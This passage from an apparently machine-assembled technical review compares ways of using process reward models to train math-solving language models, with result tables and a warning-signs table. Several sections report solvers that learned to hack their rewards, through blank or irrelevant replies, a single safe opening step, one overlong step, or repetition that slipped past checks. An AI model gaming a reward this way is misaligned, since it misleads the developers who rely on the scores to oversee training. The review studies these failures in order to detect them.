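| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

The paper reports 49.3% for step scores alone with the last solver, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. Step scores did about as well as answer checks and reached the same accuracy on MATH with about 30% as many updates. Combining the two was best for all three solvers. The five-point gain in the last row is less reliable than it looks because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined method solved nine more of those problems, while the average on the other four benchmarks rose by less than a point.

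PURE's verifier was trained on PRM800K, so the method changes how training uses step scores but not where the scores come from. It delays reward hacking but does not prevent it. With step scores alone, the solver began to exploit the verifier after about 270 updates, producing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The verifier gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without access to later text.

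Scoring a solution by its worst step may encourage the solver to stop early. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a one-step response avoids a bad step 90% of the time, but a five-step solution does so only 59% of the time. Checking the final answer as well removes most of this incentive, since a response without an answer earns nothing from the check. Adding up the step scores instead would favour padding the solution with extra steps.

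### Training on unsupervised step scores

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tested uPRM, which was trained without step labels or reference answers, as a reward within PURE. For comparison, the researchers trained a second verifier from the same model on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. They ran each combination three times. The last column shows the average score across MATH and two harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

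| Solver | Reward | MATH (500 problems) | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer checks | 80.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM | 82.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human-label PRM | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer checks | 70.0% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM | 73.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Human-label PRM | 74.7%, before collapse | 45.8%, before collapse |
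| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer checks | 74.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM | 73.2%, before hacking | 48.6%, before hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Human-label PRM | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the human-label PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With uPRM, both Math solvers completed all 532 updates without signs of reward hacking, even though uPRM finds first errors less reliably than the best supervised verifiers. However, the uPRM verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain over answer checks may come from the judgment of a larger model.

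The collapse is weaker evidence against human labels than it seems, because human labels can evidently support longer training in a different setup. Cheng and colleagues also trained a verifier on PRM800K, and their training of the same solver lasted about 270 updates. They built the verifier on a mathematics model and used half the learning rate when step scores were the only reward.

Qwen2.5-7B was the only solver that did not train stably with uPRM. With the human-label PRM, this solver collapsed after about 30 updates and began writing blank lines, which the verifier scored at about 0.65. With uPRM, it lasted about 100 updates before it learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two cases and ended there. uPRM scored this response at 0.99. A similar response to the baker problem would be "First, find how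 many rolls the baker makes."

To find out why the two verifiers failed differently, the researchers trained a third with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels that uPRM had generated. The solver stopped writing blank responses but still exploited the verifier by putting an entire solution into one long step. The researchers conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels rather than on the training method. They say they haven't established the precise cause, and the test used only one solver.

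The two papers also report different results for answer checks. Cheng and colleagues found that checking 10% of the problems kept training stable. In the uPRM experiments, checking the same proportion didn't prevent collapse with the human-label PRM, and the 1.5-billion-parameter solver collapsed sooner than it did without the checks. The uPRM researchers suggest that a larger proportion or a different weight might help. Developers should therefore treat 10% as a starting point.

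### Written feedback with a final-answer reward

Another way to limit reward hacking is to give the solver the verifier's feedback without rewarding it for satisfying the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan do this in what they call verifier-in-the-loop training. It uses the same rounds of feedback and revision as their test of the verifier, but trains the solver and keeps the verifier fixed. The reward depends only on whether the solver's final answer matches the reference answer.

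If the verifier accepts a solution with a wrong answer, the exchange ends early and the solution gets no reward. The feedback matters only if it helps the solver reach the right answer.

Wu and Raghunathan started from an 8-billion-parameter solver that ordinary training on final answers could no longer improve. One round of the new training raised its first-attempt accuracy, before it had seen any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. The same amount of additional ordinary training did not improve it.

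Wu and Raghunathan suggest that practice at revising improves the first attempt because learning from a diagnosis teaches more general reasoning skills. Another likely reason is that revised attempts succeed more often, so the solver has some successes to learn from on problems where it would nearly always fail alone.

Their verifier had learned from worked solutions, but most of the first-attempt gain did not depend on those solutions. In another run, the solver criticised its own attempts, and no part of the process used worked solutions. The table combines the hard and hardest problems.

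| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on final answers | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a worked solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Feedback from the solver itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who only wants a better solver gains 1.4 points here by training a separate verifier. Training one is more useful if the verifier will also run when the solver is in use. Both versions still need reference answers, and both would give full reward to the flawed baker solution.

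### A model that trains on its own step preferences

In process-based self-rewarding, one model writes the steps and also decides which ones are better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, have the model compare steps in pairs, because in a test with GPT-4o, pairwise comparisons agreed with people much more often than scores for whole solutions did. (They are a different group from the builders of GPRM and from the Qwen team.) The method works as follows:

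1. The model writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares every pair, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
3. The best and worst candidates become a training pair, and the solution continues from the best one.
4. Training raises the probability of the better step relative to the worse one, and the improved model starts again.

For the baker problem, a pair might be "4 × 12 = 48" and "4 × 12 = 50". If every candidate wins equally often, the model discards the previous step and tries again from that point.

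The model gets no outside judgments after the seed data, but that data relied heavily on people and a stronger model. OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 existing solutions into steps and wrote 4,679 judgments of step pairs, with explanations. Zhang and colleagues kept a judgment only if o1 gave the same verdict with the pair in either order and that verdict matched the one from a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

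The seed data produced most of the improvement. Across six benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.1% to 51.3%, and three rounds of self-rewarding then raised it to 55.7%. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 48.6%, 55.9% and 60.6%. Judging steps seems to help, because a version that judged whole solutions gained only 1.2 points from its three rounds with the smaller model and lost 1.3 with the larger one. Much of the larger model's gain from step-level self-rewarding came from two small competition sets, where it solved eight more problems out of 70. On the other four benchmarks, it gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

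On MATH, the larger model's solutions also went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better individual steps, but they acknowledge that the model's preferences as a judge also play a part. Accuracy rose too, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. Longer steps could still become a problem, because errors inside them can be missed, as happens with coarse splits.

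### The case against step rewards

The best-known argument against using PRMs in training comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek. It describes training a solver, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without a learned reward model. Instead, a program rewarded correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and responses in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. The solver learned to write longer solutions, reconsider its steps and try other approaches, though the program didn't reward any of these habits directly.

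The report gives three reasons for not using PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people cannot label at the necessary scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining it to keep up with the solver takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

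The problems behind the first two objections recur throughout work on generated labels. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, and concludes only that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the computation. It also says its failures do not show that the approach cannot work. Its report gives no figures for the PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how good the PRM was or how DeepSeek combined its scores in training.

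*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, argues that rewarding every step might also have kept the solver from learning to correct itself, a reason DeepSeek does not list. This concern applies to the worst-step rule. A solution that contains "4 × 12 = 50" and then "wait, that is 48" still has a bad step, so PURE may give it no higher a value than a solution that never corrects the mistake. The rule could therefore discourage useful exploration in models that reason at length and often try ideas that fail.

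### Replies from later work

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a solver can learn to reason well without step rewards when a program can check its answers. Answer checks may still use some problems inefficiently, because when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and training can't favor the better ones.

In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter solver initially failed every attempt on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of ordinary training reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

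When a group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers, the method of Agrawal and colleagues bases the reward on the answer check alone. When all the attempts are wrong, it uses step scores instead. It adds each step's score to those of the later steps, subtracts the group's average from this total and divides by the standard deviation. A phrase that raises every total in the group by the same amount therefore doesn't change the rewards. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less reward hacking than when summary scores from a process reward model (PRM) replaced the answer check.

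The proof covers only changes that affect the whole group alike, so it does not cover padding. Suppose one wrong solution has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.5. Adding up the scores from each step to the end gives 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the first solution, and 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the second. The average is 1.5, so training encourages the first three steps of the longer solution and none of the shorter one. Combining the gate with the worst-step rule might avoid this, but the early-stopping problem could then return. PRM scores were also least reliable on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low, and the method relies on these scores most for hard problems like those.

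*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the answer check priority over step scores, but does so by comparing step scores only among solutions with the same outcome. The flawed baker solution would be compared with other solutions that reach 84 dollars, so an accurate PRM could rank it below the correct working without ever favouring a wrong answer over a right one. According to Yang and colleagues, Posterior GRPO, a method for code, similarly rewards good reasoning only if the program is correct.

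These results, together with the earlier gains from PRIME and progress rewards, are good evidence that step scores can help in the right role. They don't yet resolve DeepSeek's objection about scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, about 20 times as many as the longest uPRM runs, and reward hacking often appears late in training. The solvers in the PURE, uPRM and VeriGate experiments also had at most 7 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while larger models gained substantially, so results at one size may not hold at another.

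The case for step rewards is stronger for tasks where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek found that fixed rules resisted reward hacking, as did a language model that compares a short answer with a known one. It acknowledges that neither works well for open-ended writing, where correctness is partly subjective. DeepSeekMath-V2 later used rewards from a learned verifier, which graded whole proofs rather than steps. For policy analysis or research, judging the steps may be the only option, as Ought argued in 2022. There is little direct evidence that step rewards work in such fields. The uPRM experiments needed no reference answers, but they were all in mathematics, where the researchers could check the results.

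### What laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek has published the most detail. The final DeepSeek-R1 used the same rule-based rewards as R1-Zero for reasoning problems, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. The last stage of training lasted 1,700 updates and used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

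Cheng and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as another success of training with checkable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the recipe for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models is not public, so the handbook's view that OpenAI used PRMs is an inference. OpenAI did publish the step labels in PRM800K, but it may or may not use such labels to train its products. None of this establishes how the leading laboratories train their models in late 2026.

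### Warning signs during training

A rising step score can mean that the solver is reasoning better or that it has learned to exploit the scorer. To tell which, a developer needs a separate set of problems with reference answers, even if the training method uses none. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a small dip in one test is not a reason to stop training. It also helps to track the number and length of steps, and how far the solver's word probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

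Repetition needs particularly close attention. In one run with doubled step rewards, Cheng and colleagues saw long, highly repetitive solutions begin to pass the answer check at update 361. By update 365, training had collapsed. Giving these solutions no reward didn't help much, because the solver learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. Their PRM didn't give the repetition low scores either, because its training data contained no such repetition. They saved a copy of the solver every 50 updates, so they could lose up to 50 updates of progress in a collapse this fast.

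Some of the responses below come from these experiments, while others, such as stopping early and fixing the step boundaries, are reasonable precautions that the experiments did not test.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The step score rises while answer accuracy stays flat or falls | The solver is exploiting the verifier | Stop, return to the last good copy, and let answer checks decide wherever they can. Retrain the verifier on the solver's recent solutions |
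| Planning increases but fewer solutions reach an answer | Training adds up the step scores | Use the worst-step rule |
| Responses suddenly become very short and the solver moves far from its starting point | Blank responses or a single safe step earn high scores | Return to an earlier copy, add or strengthen answer checks, and try a verifier that reads the whole response |
| Solutions have fewer but much longer steps | The reward calculation penalises extra steps, or the judge prefers long ones | Average the comparison reward over tokens instead of steps, and set step boundaries by a fixed rule before scoring |
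| Repeated phrases appear in solutions that pass the answer check | The solver has found a pattern that the checks miss | Stop at once, return to a copy from before the repetition, lower the weight on step scores and add examples of repetition to the verifier's training data |
| Every attempt fails on many problems | The problems are too hard for answer checks to guide training | Use step scores on those problems only, or give the solver written feedback and reward the final answer |
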